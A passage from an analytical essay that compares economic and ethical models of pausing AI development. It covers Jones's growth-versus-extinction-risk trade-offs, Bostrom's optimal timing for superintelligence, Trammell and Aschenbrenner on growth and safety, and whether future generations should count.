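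This makes the pause less harmful, since cures would arrive five months late instead of twelve. But it also gives safety researchers their extra time at the wrong stage. They would get an extra year with today's models and seven months less with the more capable ones, which are more dangerous and probably more informative.

The objection is strongest against a pause that ends all at once. An agreement could limit chips as well as research, or limit how fast developers could advance after the pause. Companies could also use the extra chips for safety research or to serve customers. Investors might pay for fewer chips if nobody was allowed to train better models with them, and computing power would then grow more slowly than Gan assumes.

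### How much risk growth is worth

Jones asks what chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. If c is consumption, with the current American average set to 1, a year of life has the value

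u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c if γ is 1.

Being dead has a value of 0, and the constant ū makes being alive worth more than that. Jones chooses ū so that the average American values a year of life at six years' worth of consumption. This matches a common American estimate of about $250,000 for a year of life, compared with annual consumption of about $40,000.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, and using AI for another year is worth the risk until that ratio reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, they reach that point when they are 55 times richer, after 40 years and a 33 percent cumulative risk of extinction. If γ is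 2, they reach it when they are 57 percent richer, after four and a half years and a 4 percent cumulative risk. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, they shouldn't use the AI at all under either value of γ, because the expected loss would be 12 percent of a year's consumption, more than the 10 percent they would gain.

The second model has a single risk at the start, after which the survivors enjoy the benefits. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

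| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row shows why γ matters so much. In the model's units, the future is worth 325 without AI, 342 with 10 percent growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Growth adds little because Americans already have most of the well-being that consumption can provide. Jones (2025) notes in slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. Risking 325 to get 342 is worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything is below 4.9 percent. Longer lives don't lose value this way, and halving the death rate raises the value of the future to 458.

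Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate of γ, which would put the cut-off for growth alone at about 10 percent. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they would have reason to accept more risk than rich people would.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, but the same formulas can be used to estimate the harm from waiting. Delaying 10 percent growth by one year would be as bad as raising the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points if γ is 1, 0.2 if it is 2, and 0.1 if it is 3. Once the deaths and the other dangers are included, a joint delay of one year would have to lower the risk by at least 0.2 to 1.6 points to be worthwhile.

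Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added the option of waiting to the model. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

Spending money might also make AI safer without a delay, though it can't completely replace time. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases he considers, the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP (about $330 billion) a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

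### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people now alive, whom he assumes to have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, deaths would be so rare that people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would therefore lengthen the average life if

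(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If people gained only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should take such a risk when waiting could reduce it. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait. If p is the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterward, the best delay in years is

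t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
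| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are short when safety work is very fast, because it soon finishes. They are often also short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed.

Many of these waits are too short because the model overstates how many people would die early in a delay. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. The actual rate is 0.75 percent, less than a third of that, because most people are young or middle-aged. With the actual rate, the wait for a 5 percent risk that halves every year rises from seven months to about 2.4 years. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, it rises from eight months to about ten years, even allowing for people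 getting older.

Bostrom also considers cases where people care less about the distant future and life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today. Each year of waiting is then also a year without that better life. The death rate matters less here, but correcting it still changes the result at 20 percent risk from launching immediately to waiting more than two years.

Whether a delay is in someone's interest depends partly on their age. An 85-year-old American has roughly a 9 percent chance of dying within a year, so if superintelligence could prevent that death, a year's delay would be in that person's interest only if it lowered the risk from superintelligence by about 9 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, since people who are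 old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. He argues that they will learn most about its safety once they can study the real system. This conflicts with Amodei's view that researchers already learn a great deal from current models. It also requires developers to pause when they have the most to lose by pausing. Bostrom accepts that a developer in a close race has little room to pause alone, and suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time.

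He worries about pauses that come too early or last too long. If nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. A ban with an exception for the military could move AI work into secret programs, and a temporary ban could gradually become permanent.

Bostrom says the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* don't by themselves support any particular policy. A reader on LessWrong replied that the paper assumes away most of the moral and practical problems, but that people would quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's paper considers, and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

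### Whether faster growth is safer

Aschenbrenner, who also wrote *Situational Awareness*, and Trammell argue that slowing technology down can make a catastrophe more likely. Some existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, add risk every year until something makes the world safer. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety is 100 years away, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. Doubling the speed of technological progress would cut the wait to 50 years and the total risk to about 4.9 percent.

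They also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety. Risk would therefore rise at first and later fall, as some pollution has in countries that grew rich. In their simulation, risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and jumping ten years ahead today would raise humanity's chance of long-term survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point for each year gained, so by this estimate even a small improvement in AI safety would justify a short delay.

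Other dangers, such as losing control of a new AI model, come from developing something new, and the effect of speed on them is less clear. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). The total stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. People who worry about racing in effect believe that ζ is above 1, because faster development leaves less time to test and correct each model.

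Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good safety policy can make speed less harmful. Faster progress gives governments more reason to protect people, and one precaution may cover several new technologies at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, helps limit the risk from every biology experiment under way. But this assumes that governments choose the best policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the expected spending on safety, and a race is one way coordination can fail.

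The argument also assumes that safety technology speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if dangerous technology speeds up alone, the chance of survival can fall to zero. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version of their paper, cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that unsafe AI gains more from extra people and computing power than safe AI does. If so, faster growth would widen the gap between the two.

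In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a strong objection to stopping all technological progress forever, but a weaker one to slowing AI for a few years while medicine, energy and safety research continue.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's models and the break-even table count only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that would be 130 billion people over the next thousand years. Counting them makes extinction about 17 times as bad. A delay would do them little harm, since even then most would be born after the cures arrived.

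The next table assumes that both countries slow down, that the risk from AI starts at 10 percent, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of it. It also assumes that AI would prevent all deaths and remove the 0.1 percent yearly risk of other catastrophes:

| Who counts | Fall in risk needed for another year's delay | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.85 points | 2 or 3 years |
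| Also everyone born in the next 1,000 years | 0.14 points | 19 years |
| Also everyone in an unlimited future | 0.10 points | 22 years |

Even with an unlimited future at stake, waiting would stop making sense once another year of safety work removed less risk than the year itself added, because a nuclear war or pandemic could destroy that future too. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also weighed the danger of deploying AGI against the danger of waiting, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. Selfish people who cared about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

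In Jones's model, if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. The second result assumes that the choice is now or never. If people can wait a few years and then build safer AI, later generations get their longer lives either way, and caring about them becomes a reason to wait.

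The main argument for counting future people is that when someone is born seems no more relevant to the value of their life than where they are born. Most people already accept some duty to later generations, such as a duty to store nuclear waste so that it won't poison anyone in 500 years. That duty is hard to explain through the interests of particular people alone. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living near carelessly stored waste might never have existed under a more careful policy. They couldn't then say that the careless policy had made them worse off.

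The argument against counting possible future people is that nobody suffers from never being born. Failing to create a happy person seems very different from killing one, and few people think couples have a duty to have as many happy children as they can. Counting trillions of possible people could also justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in risk. Nobody knows how many people there will be or whether their lives will be good.

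A person can reject a duty to create future people and still want to avoid extinction for reasons other than their own death. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom accepted that existing people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. His calculation leaves out these wishes, so it probably understates how bad a catastrophe would be even for existing people.

### Which disagreements are about facts

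The largest disagreements are factual, and most are hard to settle in advance. They include how likely a catastrophe is, how much a year of safety work would reduce that risk, how many deaths superintelligence could prevent, and how much a delay would help China. Someone who thinks a year's joint delay would lower the risk by two percentage points has reason to support it under any of the value judgments above, at least for the population as a whole. Under most of them, someone who thinks it would lower the risk by a hundredth of a point has reason to oppose it. Value judgments change the answer mainly when the estimated reduction is between about 0.1 and 1.6 points.

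Whether future people count and how much extra weight the old and sick should get are questions of values. So is whether a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones treats the two as equally bad, because each person's chance of dying is the same, but he notes that many people would disagree.

Economists can estimate γ from how people work, save and buy insurance. But using people's attitudes toward ordinary risks to make decisions about the survival of the species requires a moral judgment.

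Bostrom's comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent. A patient may accept a dangerous operation, but a surgeon can't operate on someone who refuses, even if the odds are good. A developer who launched superintelligence would make that choice for 8.3 billion people, including many who would rather wait.
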